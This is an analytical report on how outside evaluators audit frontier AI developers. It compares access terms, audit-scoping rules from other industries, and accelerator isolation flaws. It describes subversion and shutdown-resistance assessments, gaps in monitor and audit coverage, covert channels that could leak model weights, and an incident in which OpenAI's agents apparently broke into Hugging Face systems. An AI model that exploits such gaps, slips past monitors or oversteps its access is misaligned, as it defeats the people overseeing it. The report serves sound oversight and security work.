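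METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has also announced work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on evaluations and adversarial testing. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the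 companies they assess.

Reports disagree about what METR can't access. CNA's fuller report says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. But CNA's earlier, shorter report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as things Anthropic may redact, as does UA.News. The difference matters because if METR may read customers' transcripts, it can discover that customers are using Claude for cyberattacks, even if it can't publish the transcripts. Otherwise, it needs an indirect method or has to take Anthropic's word. Knowing how large the model is and how it works would also help an auditor check a claim about training compute, although the cluster's records offer another way to do so.

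Even on the broader reading, employee-level access lets METR see only what an employee in a comparable job can see. A risk analyst is unlikely to have an administrator's view of the sign-on system, and even less likely to have one of the machines that Anthropic rents from Amazon or SpaceX. If METR wanted to know whether the owner of a rented cluster could copy weights from the cluster's memory, this access would give it Anthropic's contracts and risk assessments at best. Having six people on site also doesn't mean that anyone has looked at a particular system. Until METR publishes something, outsiders know only what it could examine.

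Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Both give outsiders daily access, but bank examiners have legal authority to be there and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro quotes the announcement as listing model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. No single assessor gets all of this for the whole company.

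Apollo's team of six will spend four months on the four claims about subversion described in the previous section. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of its interventions in training, and its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. But UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it might be unfavourable.

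The terms on conversations are more restrictive. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in June, Apollo can report it if it can confirm this from the logs. If the logs are missing, which is more worrying, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

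METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. In the first phase, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. METR can query relevant checkpoints and read the run's monitoring alerts and records of the model's attempts. It sets its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

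Of the four, Transluce has been unusually open about its terms. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing selected alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. They will see many transcripts from training and evaluation runs, the documentation for OpenAI's safety cases (its written arguments that a model is safe enough), and a handful of models, at least one of which exists only inside the company. They can ask OpenAI for more, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce.

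Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about internal-only models. Outside assessment would add the most for these models, because outsiders can already test released ones to some extent. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, which might lead the company to fix something but won't help outsiders decide whether to trust OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with a broader assessment of about eight weeks, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

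Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it has little in common with an audit, in which the auditor reports to someone other than the developer.

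The table sets the terms of the reviews side by side.

| Review | Team and time | Who sets the scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | Team not stated; February to March 2026 | Not stated; the same kinds of access at each company | METR writes the report; companies approve non-public details |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no end date stated | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices, within Anthropic's limits | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
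| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Four agreed claims; OpenAI authorises models, periods and staff | Two reports, after redactions; limits on using conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Agreement limits it to one training run; METR sets priorities within it | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Team not stated; six weeks | Agreed list; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Editorial control, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
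| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

### Is this "employee-like access"?

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers say the pilots fall well short of this, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

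OpenAI responds in part that the access is deep where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says that assessors will use some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers have, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. The company also says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but they don't show that it meets Altman's promise.

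On that narrower question the critics are clearly right, and one of the assessors, Transluce, agrees that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The harshest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. The researchers may not be neutral, having just lost their jobs, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones, another strong critic, is suing OpenAI. But the critics' main factual points, such as the approved lists of staff and the missing Slack access, either match the published terms or are undisputed in OpenAI's reply.

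How useful the pilots are depends on the claim being checked. For a study of a single training run, METR may get most of what it needs from the checkpoints, the model's attempts and the monitoring records. It's harder to check that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo would need to know every place where employees use models, and a list from OpenAI contains only the places that OpenAI remembered or chose to include. An auditor often learns of a missing system because someone mentions it in passing, and Von Arx says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Restrictions on conversation can therefore leave systems out of an audit even if no one formally excludes them.

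TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. He argues that only training data and evaluation logs can reveal whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. Apollo says that an independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including to all relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer would like to hide unfavourable information. It accepted less access for the pilot, which it treats as a first step.

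There is a case for keeping some of the limits. Slack at a large company contains legal advice, personnel disputes and customers' secrets, so giving an outsider a copy is a security risk. More access also means more to read. Mother Jones notes that the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. In six weeks, a team with access to the whole company might produce a vaguer report than a team with a single well-chosen question. But the amount of material is at least as good a reason to add time and people as to restrict access. To limit the security risk, a developer could let assessors search Slack on its premises but not take copies away.

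### The twelve systems against each review

Suppose the example developer went through the Illinois audit and each of these reviews on the terms above. In the table below, a system is "covered" if the published terms, or the summaries of the law, include its controls or records of what models did there. Being able to query a model doesn't count as covering the machines that hold it. A system is "excluded" if the terms close it to the reviewer, and "not stated" if they do neither. The standard for "covered" is generous, since the records of one training run are enough to count for A.

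| | System | SB 315 | METR, four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rented training cluster | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | Serving machines | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
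| C | Weight store | Covered | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| D | Control plane | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| E | Build and release pipeline | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| F | Sign-on and secrets store | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
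| G | Coding-agent platform | Covered | Covered | Not stated | Covered | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| H | Evaluation sandboxes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not stated |
| I | Outside testing firm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| J | Customers' models and copies | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded, if customer data is off limits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
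| K | Payroll | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| L | Recommendation system | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

METR's review of Anthropic has the widest access, yet none of its systems is marked "covered". Anthropic gave METR's staff the access of a certain kind of employee instead of a list of systems, so they can presumably look at G and H, although the published terms mention neither. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, so for Apollo "not stated" probably means no access. A reader who sees only the published terms can't easily tell whether a system is open to the reviewer, closed, or forgotten.

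This hardly matters for payroll, but none of the seven columns mentions D, E or F, which together control who can run, change or copy a model. An Illinois auditor could include them as internal controls, and METR's staff at Anthropic could ask to see their equivalents. An assessor at OpenAI would have to ask for access beyond the agreed scope to examine them.

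## How do audits in other industries decide which connected systems count?

The rules for auditing card payments, defence contractors, power grids and nuclear plants cover the sign-on system, unlike the published terms of the AI reviews. They do so because they include systems that hold nothing valuable themselves but can affect something valuable. They agree much less about whether to include payroll systems, and least about whether to include an unrelated job that runs on the same machine as the protected asset.

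Three of the example developer's systems are a good test of these rules: F (sign-on), K (payroll, which uses F) and L (the recommendation system, which runs on the training cluster, A). The card and defence rules protect data, which we take to be the model's weights. The grid and nuclear rules protect working systems, which we take to be those that guard the weights against theft and monitor the model.

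### Payment cards

Shops, banks and payment processors follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), published by an industry body, the PCI Security Standards Council. According to Malone's *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2026), the Council asked for comments on the current version, 4.0.1, in June 2026 and published new guidance for it in July. The standard protects account data, which means the card number, accompanying details such as the expiry date, and secrets that authenticate a payment, such as the PIN.

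The boundary starts with the cardholder data environment, which includes every machine, person and process that stores, processes or transmits account data, plus any machine with unrestricted connectivity to those. The standard also covers anything else that could affect the data's security, even if no card number passes through it. The PCI Security Standards Council lists authentication servers, the tools that start and place software containers, and the code repositories that feed the protected environment. These correspond closely to F, D (the control plane) and E (the build pipeline). Which requirements apply to a system in scope depends on what it does and where it is.

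A company can keep a system out of scope by segmentation, which means separating it technically from the card data. Without segmentation the company has a "flat" network, where one machine with card data brings every other machine into scope. A system is out of scope only if it couldn't affect the security of the card data even after an attacker had compromised it. The Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017), which predates the current version of the standard, applies this test even to an attacker with administrative access. A system that can reach the card environment only through a single permitted port stays in scope, so that the assessor can check the controls on that port.

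The guidance recommends assuming that everything is in scope until someone verifies otherwise. Anyone who wants to exclude a system must therefore show that it is out of scope, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar rule for the most thorough AI audits. Showing this has become harder because, as the Council acknowledges in *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024), modern network designs complicate both scoping and segmentation.

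The company confirms its scope at least every 12 months and after any significant change. Service providers have had to do this every six months since 31 March 2025, according to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard's text. The assessor then checks the company's work and verifies that the segmentation is adequate. Under the 2017 guidance, testers must also try to break through the segmentation at least once a year, or every six months at a service provider.

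Companies had to validate their scope under earlier versions too, but the Cloud Security Alliance says many neglected it because assessors did not give it a firm pass or fail. Version 4.0 made scope validation a requirement that assessors mark like any other. A frontier AI audit could easily mark it the same way.

The 2017 guidance includes a worked example that nearly settles F and K. A company has a card environment, a corporate network, and a zone of shared services, such as sign-on, that both use. The shared services are fully in scope. The corporate network can stay out of scope even though its staff log in through the shared services, as long as firewalls block all traffic between it and the card environment, the accounts they log in with have no access to card data, and testers confirm that these controls work. So F is in scope, and K is out of scope if the developer meets the same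 conditions.

But the Council warns that its example doesn't address an attacker who takes over an administrator's account on the corporate network and uses it to enter the card environment. It recommends limiting each administrator account to the machines where that person has an assigned role. This is probably the most worrying attack at a developer where everyone uses one sign-on system, so the auditor shouldn't leave payroll out of the audit just because of the firewalls.

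The example doesn't cover a system like L. If L's jobs are on the same network segment as machines that load the weights, L belongs to the protected environment, the strictest category, even though it only recommends shoes. L could leave that category only if the partition between its jobs and the training jobs passed the compromise test. The partition might not pass because, according to the guidance, virtual machines usually share an underlying host, which could connect one partition to another.

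### Defence contractors

The US Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check how its contractors protect controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. The scoping rule for Level 2, the middle of three levels, sorts all of a contractor's assets into five categories (32 CFR 170.19).

| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor does |
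|---|---|---|
| Controlled information assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits the information | Assesses it against all Level 2 requirements |
| Security protection assets | Anything that provides security for the systems in scope | Assesses it against the requirements relevant to that job |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Anything that could handle the information but isn't meant to, because of the contractor's policies and procedures | Reads the security plan; makes a limited check if something raises questions |
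| Specialized assets | Equipment that can handle the information but that nobody can fully secure, such as test equipment and industrial controls | Reads the security plan |
| Out-of-scope assets | Anything that can't handle the information and doesn't protect systems that do | Nothing |

F is a security protection asset. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) treats passwords that give access to the protected environment as a kind of sensitive data, because they would help an attacker. An assessor would examine how F verifies people's identities and protects their credentials, but wouldn't apply requirements unrelated to those jobs.

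To leave a system out, the contractor must separate it from the protected information. The separation can be physical, with no connection between the two, or logical, with software or network equipment that prevents data from moving between them. The contractor doesn't have to document these systems but must be ready to justify leaving them out. An AI developer's payroll system would qualify if nobody could move model weights onto its servers and it played no part in protecting the weights.

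Suppose a developer's payroll servers could receive the model weights and only company policy prevented it. CMMC, the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, would class the servers as contractor risk managed assets. The assessor would review the security plan and, if it was good enough, would not assess the servers further. Any limited check must not materially increase the length or cost of the assessment. PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, would put the same servers fully in scope, because a policy doesn't count as segmentation unless technical controls enforce it.

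The category matters even more for L. The machines under it hold weights during training, so the assessor would examine them in full. But L's own software could plausibly count as something that can reach the weights but isn't meant to, in which case the assessor would only read the developer's account of it. That is a weak check on a job whose label might be false. The Department of Defense seems to accept this weakness only below Level 3, its highest level. At Level 3, it treats contractor risk managed assets as though they held the protected information. Frontier model weights are valuable enough that an AI auditor should probably follow Level 3 here.

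The contractor specifies the scope before the assessment begins. An accredited private assessor then examines the systems in it, and the contractor affirms its compliance every year. A merger, a network expansion or another significant change to the boundary requires a new assessment. The Department can also send its own assessors. If they find the contractor hasn't met the rules, their result overrides the existing certification, and the contractor can lose eligibility for further contracts. Outside evaluators at AI companies have no comparable recourse if they think a developer drew its boundary too narrowly.

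### The power grid

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces the cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. These Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the computer systems that operate the grid. Utilities rate these systems by the harm their loss or misuse could do.

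CIP counts two kinds of connected systems. Systems that control or monitor access to the protected ones count because of their function, so F is included. Any other device on the same protected network also counts because it is there, and it takes the highest rating present on that network. If a utility puts an office printer on the network of a top-rated control system, the printer gets the top rating too. Nobody has to work out what an attacker could do with the printer, so the rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute.

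A utility can avoid this rule by moving the device to another network, provided the device doesn't control access to the protected systems. So for K, the result depends almost entirely on how the developer arranges its networks. A payroll program on a separate office network is out of scope, but the same program on the training cluster's network would get the cluster's rating, even though its connection to the model is no more meaningful.

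L is harder because, as Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains, the older CIP standards were built around identifiable physical equipment, which causes problems when several operating systems share one machine. Under these standards, L would probably be covered along with the hardware it runs on, at the highest rating.

In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (19 March 2026), FERC approved 11 revised standards and four new terms, including "Virtual Cyber Asset" and "Shared Cyber Infrastructure". The second term covers hardware that supports systems both inside and outside the protected group, which describes A well. The shared machines therefore count in their own right, and an auditor can consider L separately. An auditor might leave out L, but L's harmlessness would not justify leaving out A.

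The revised standards should become mandatory in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but FERC's formula is the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026, which gives 1 July. Utilities can adopt the standards earlier. When the manufacturer GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud computing, FERC replied that this was outside the proceeding, so the order is less useful for a cluster that somebody else owns.

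Utilities identify their own systems, and NERC and its regional bodies check compliance through audits and spot-checks. FERC's order shows that a boundary can look complete even when the controls inside it are missing. Some equipment can't meet some requirements, and utilities used to need approval for each exception. Under the revised standards, a utility decides for itself whether a system can meet a requirement and, if it can't, chooses another protection. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade group, argued that regulators could monitor these decisions through audits and other existing checks.

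FERC disagreed. It accepted that the old approvals were slow, but it wouldn't rely on audits alone to show how many exceptions utilities were taking and why. It directed NERC to write clear criteria for exceptions, make utilities report each one, and send FERC a yearly summary. An AI developer might similarly put A inside the boundary and then explain that the cluster's hardware can't record who reads its memory. The auditor should ask for a list of these exceptions as well as of systems.

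### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its main cybersecurity rule for American nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009, according to an NRC overview of its work since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rule protects safety, security, and emergency preparedness functions, including communications with people off the site. It also covers support systems "which if compromised would adversely impact" those functions, in the words of an NRC guide. Plants under a newer rule, 73.110, have separate guidance in NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

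Support systems count because safety functions can depend on them. If the controls for a nuclear plant's emergency pump overheat without air conditioning, an attacker can disable the pump by switching off the air conditioning, however well the controls themselves are protected. The auditor therefore has to include the air conditioning, even though it isn't nuclear equipment. A system is out of scope if compromising it would harm none of the protected functions, directly or indirectly.

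In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, asked the NRC to limit the rule largely to digital equipment that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, according to NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The NRC (2021) denied the petition, though there is a sensible case for such a limit, because protecting minor equipment takes time that a plant could spend on the reactor.

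A developer could make the same proposal about F, the sign-on system. F can't copy the weights by itself, because somebody has to use the credentials it issues. A rule limited to direct causes would therefore give the developer a decent argument for leaving F out. That argument fails under the existing nuclear rule, because the protection on the weight store stops working if an attacker takes over F.

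Payroll would normally be out of scope, but the word "support" gives the auditor a reason to check whether K supports a security function. At some companies, adding someone to the staff database automatically creates an account for them. If K works this way, a false employee record could produce a real credential, so K would support a security function. It wouldn't if it only used F to let payroll clerks log in.

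L would count only if compromising it could harm the protection or monitoring of the model. It would count if it could read the memory of a training job. It would also count if it could take up so much of A's machine time that the monitors running there stopped, even if L never touched the weights. Slowing down a training run would be expensive but wouldn't matter under a safety rule.

The plant's operator has to protect the right systems, and the NRC inspects plants to check that this has been done. Applying this rule takes more judgement than applying the grid's rule, because an inspector can see which network a device is on but has to understand the plant to know what depends on that device.

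### Where the verdicts differ

| | F: sign-on system | K: payroll | L: recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | In | Out if tests show that it's isolated; otherwise in | In, unless tests show that it's isolated |
| CMMC Level 2 | In, for its security functions | Out if separated; otherwise mostly a review of documents | Mostly a review of documents, though the shared machines get a full assessment |
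| NERC CIP | In | Out on a separate network; at the highest rating if on the protected one | Probably in under the older standards; under the revised ones the shared machines are in and L could be out |
| 10 CFR 73.54 | In | Out, unless a security function depends on it | In only if compromising it could harm a protected function |

The most useful result is that all of these rules include F, the system that decides who gets in. The rules come from a private industry body, a military buyer and two civilian regulators, which had different assets to protect and no reason to coordinate. An AI audit that leaves F out would need a very good explanation, and it would not be enough that F holds no model weights.

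The rules classify K differently because they use different tests. The grid rule is based on where a system is, the defence rule on what it could handle, and the card and nuclear rules mainly on what damage it could cause. Location is the quickest to check, but it can bring in a harmless program or miss a harmful one. If payroll were on its own network and created accounts in F, a location rule would leave it out, while the card and nuclear rules would include it. The auditor could use location to make a first list and then add anything that F, D or E depends on.

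For L, the disagreement is partly about what counts as one system. If the unit is the machine, the audit must include both L and the training job or neither. If the unit is the job, an auditor can treat them separately, but only by trusting the software that isolates them. The revised grid standards handle this best because they give the shared layer its own term and leave the jobs that run on it for a separate decision.

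None of these rules fully deals with the risk of an unreleased model disguised as one of L's jobs. The rules for connected systems are based on what L could reach, and a disguised model might reach nothing. PCI DSS comes closest, because it requires a company to identify every location of account data before deciding which systems the audit covers. An equivalent rule for weights would require looking for models on all the developer's machines, including those that supposedly run something else.

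### Have breaches started outside the boundary?

In its 2017 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council says attackers commonly break into a system the company considered out of scope, use it to reach other systems, and eventually find card data. It also warns that compromises of connected systems often lead to card data theft. The Council hears about many breaches, but its guidance gives no counts and names no cases.

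This is fairly weak evidence that a wider boundary prevents breaches. Attackers prefer poorly protected systems, so they would tend to start outside the boundary wherever a company drew it. The Council doesn't compare companies that scoped narrowly with similar companies that didn't, which would be necessary to know whether narrow scoping raises the risk.

The pattern is better evidence of mistakes in applying the rule than of a flaw in the rule itself. If attackers reached the card data from an excluded system, that system failed the Council's test for exclusion, at least on the day of the attack. Either the company was wrong about the system's isolation or the isolation had stopped working. A broader definition of "connected" wouldn't necessarily have helped, but a tester who tried to cross the boundary might have found the path before the attackers did. This is a reason for AI auditors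 to spend money on attacking the boundary around K before they spend it on examining K in full.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A card number has a standard format, so everyone can agree on what one is and software can search for stray copies. Model weights have no such standard definition, and a developer may have half-trained checkpoints, compressed versions, versions that customers have fine-tuned, and smaller models trained on the big model's answers. The auditor's definition of "the weights" determines whether J, the customers' fine-tuned models and copies, counts as protected. PCI DSS can define card data in a glossary, but an AI auditor has to agree on a definition of the weights with the developer before drawing the boundary.

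Card data also does nothing by itself. The scoping rules for card data and defence information cover the systems from which someone could read, change or control the asset, which could be called its inbound reach. This approach works well for the theft of weights but badly for a model with tools and credentials, because the model can affect systems that have no path back to its weights. Hugging Face's systems would probably have been outside OpenAI's boundary under such a rule until OpenAI's agents broke into them.

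The grid and nuclear rules are a closer match because they protect equipment that can hurt people when it goes wrong. But they still start with the equipment and cover whatever could interfere with it. A reactor doesn't look for passwords or write to a code repository to finish a task, so nuclear inspectors have had no reason to list everything a reactor might log in to.

Some of the usual ways to shrink a boundary are also less useful to AI developers. The Council advises companies to keep card data in as few places as possible, and a storage supplier that holds only encrypted card data, without access to the keys, may be able to exclude that data from its own scope. A developer could treat encrypted backups of the weights the same way. But A and B need working copies, so this exemption helps least with the largest and most widely shared machines.

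A developer's mistakes are also harder to undo, because it can't recall a stolen copy of its weights the way a bank can cancel and replace a stolen card. The standard in the 2017 guidance is "reasonable assurance" that nobody can use an excluded system to reach card data, which is sensible when most losses are limited and recoverable. An auditor deciding whether to leave L out should ask for stronger proof of isolation than a card assessor would.

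## When can part of a shared machine or cluster be left out?

An auditor can leave out an unrelated program when it couldn't affect the protected work on the same machines, even if an attacker controlled it. The audit must still cover the machines and the software that separates the program from the protected work. At the example developer, the auditor might therefore leave out L (the recommendation system) but not A (the training cluster it runs on).

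Whether L can be left out depends on what it shares with the training jobs. Two jobs might share an accelerator, the server around it, the software that starts their containers, the links between servers, the storage, the control plane, or only the building and the equipment for managing it remotely. Operators have ways to separate jobs at each layer, but researchers have broken several of these methods since 2025. An auditor has to check every layer, because good separation at one doesn't help if the jobs are poorly separated at another.

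### Inside one accelerator

Small jobs don't need a whole accelerator. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that data centres may share fractions of an accelerator to keep it busy.

The simplest way to share a chip is to let jobs take turns on it for a fraction of a second each. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service divides up the computing units so that jobs can run at the same time, but the jobs still share memory and caches, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each job its own computing units, memory and part of the cache. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) describes MIG as the practical upper limit of isolation in NVIDIA's current products.

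But MIG partitions still share some hardware. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU to an ordinary processor, and found that its partitions share the hardware that decides when to move data from the processor's memory to the GPU's. Programs in separate partitions could use this to send each other about 8,500 bits a second, with an error rate of 1.5%. Through a related weakness, a spying program could identify the language model running in a neighbouring partition with about 90% accuracy, and estimate the length of the text with an average error of about five tokens.

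NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share its NVLink interconnect. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't need a shared interconnect. For an auditor, the seriousness depends on what might leak. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 30 years to leak at that speed, and the thief would need an accomplice program inside the training job. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. If L shared a thousand accelerators with the training job, a thousand channels in parallel could cut the 30 years to 11 days. So MIG alone doesn't justify leaving L out, at least on this chip.

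A neighbour may also be able to change what is in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads parts of a memory chip so rapidly that nearby bits flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such attack on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the A6000, which is common in workstations. The researchers flipped only eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The attack assumed that attacker and victim took turns on one GPU and that error correction was off. The researchers expected MIG to block the attack because it keeps different users' data apart in memory. They also recommended turning on error correction, which slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

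About a year later, error correction no longer protected the same card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intense attack that produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation models with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, the attack caused errors that crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and in a test without other tenants it took administrator control of the server.

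Neither team flipped any bits in the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind found in data-centre chips such as the A100. This is reassuring if A consists of such chips, but their memory automatically corrects single-bit errors, which could have hidden some flips. An auditor should record the type of memory in each accelerator, because confirming that error correction is on gives much less assurance now than it did in 2025. L should certainly stay in scope if it alternates with a training job on a vulnerable chip.

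Jobs that never run at the same time can still leak data through what they leave in memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears an accelerator's memory properly, the next tenant may be able to read what remains. L runs on A's spare capacity, so it may start on an accelerator that held model weights a few seconds earlier.

### The server and its containers

Each accelerator sits in a host, a server with its own processor, memory and operating system. Operators often package jobs in containers, which have their own files but share the host's operating system. Virtual machines each have their own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among them. The most cautious choice is a dedicated host, which runs jobs for only one customer or team.

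*NVIDIAScape*, published by the cloud security firm Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs. A malicious container could take full control of the host and from there steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and the demonstration needed only a three-line file. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results.

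NVIDIA learned of the flaw on 17 May and published its security bulletin on 15 July. During those two months, an auditor who only checked that the operator had acted on every published warning would have missed the flaw. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and recommends adding at least one that is, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, but its advice seems sound because it had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier. If only containers separate L from a training job on the same host, the auditor should treat the two as one system.

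Confidential computing is meant for tenants who don't fully trust the owner of the machine. The hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory and lets the tenant check which software is running. NVIDIA's version assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so tenants don't share a chip. This would help with A and B (the serving machines), which belong to other companies.

But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the host's processor, and that vendors don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The owner of A has the chips in its own building, so encryption doesn't justify leaving the owner's staff and premises out of the audit.

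### Links, storage and remote management

Accelerators in the same rack often exchange data over NVLink, while a network such as InfiniBand connects the racks. An operator can partition the network so that L's servers have no route to the training servers. Testers can check this partition in much the same way as they check the segmentation around payment-card systems, but passing may provide less assurance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the heaviest traffic in a training cluster is internal, which makes traditional segmentation and inspection less useful.

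Jobs can also leak information over a link even when they can't access each other's data. In *NVBleed* (2025), two programs signalled to each other over NVLink at more than 70,000 bits a second, with an error rate just under 5%. The researchers also found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, and used it to spy on a graphics program with an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) above 88%. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's assurance that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Giving L its own accelerators may therefore not be enough if they have a direct link to the training job's.

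Storage is easier to separate. The developer can keep the weights and the shopping data in different accounts with different encryption keys, so that L's jobs can't open the weights. But a storage administrator who controls both accounts could still open them, so the audit must cover the storage service even when it leaves out L's data.

Two jobs in different racks still share the building's power and cooling, and usually the system for managing servers remotely. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor that works independently of the server's operating system. Administrators use it to restart the machine and update its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson report known weaknesses in these controllers, including full remote access and a route into the host.

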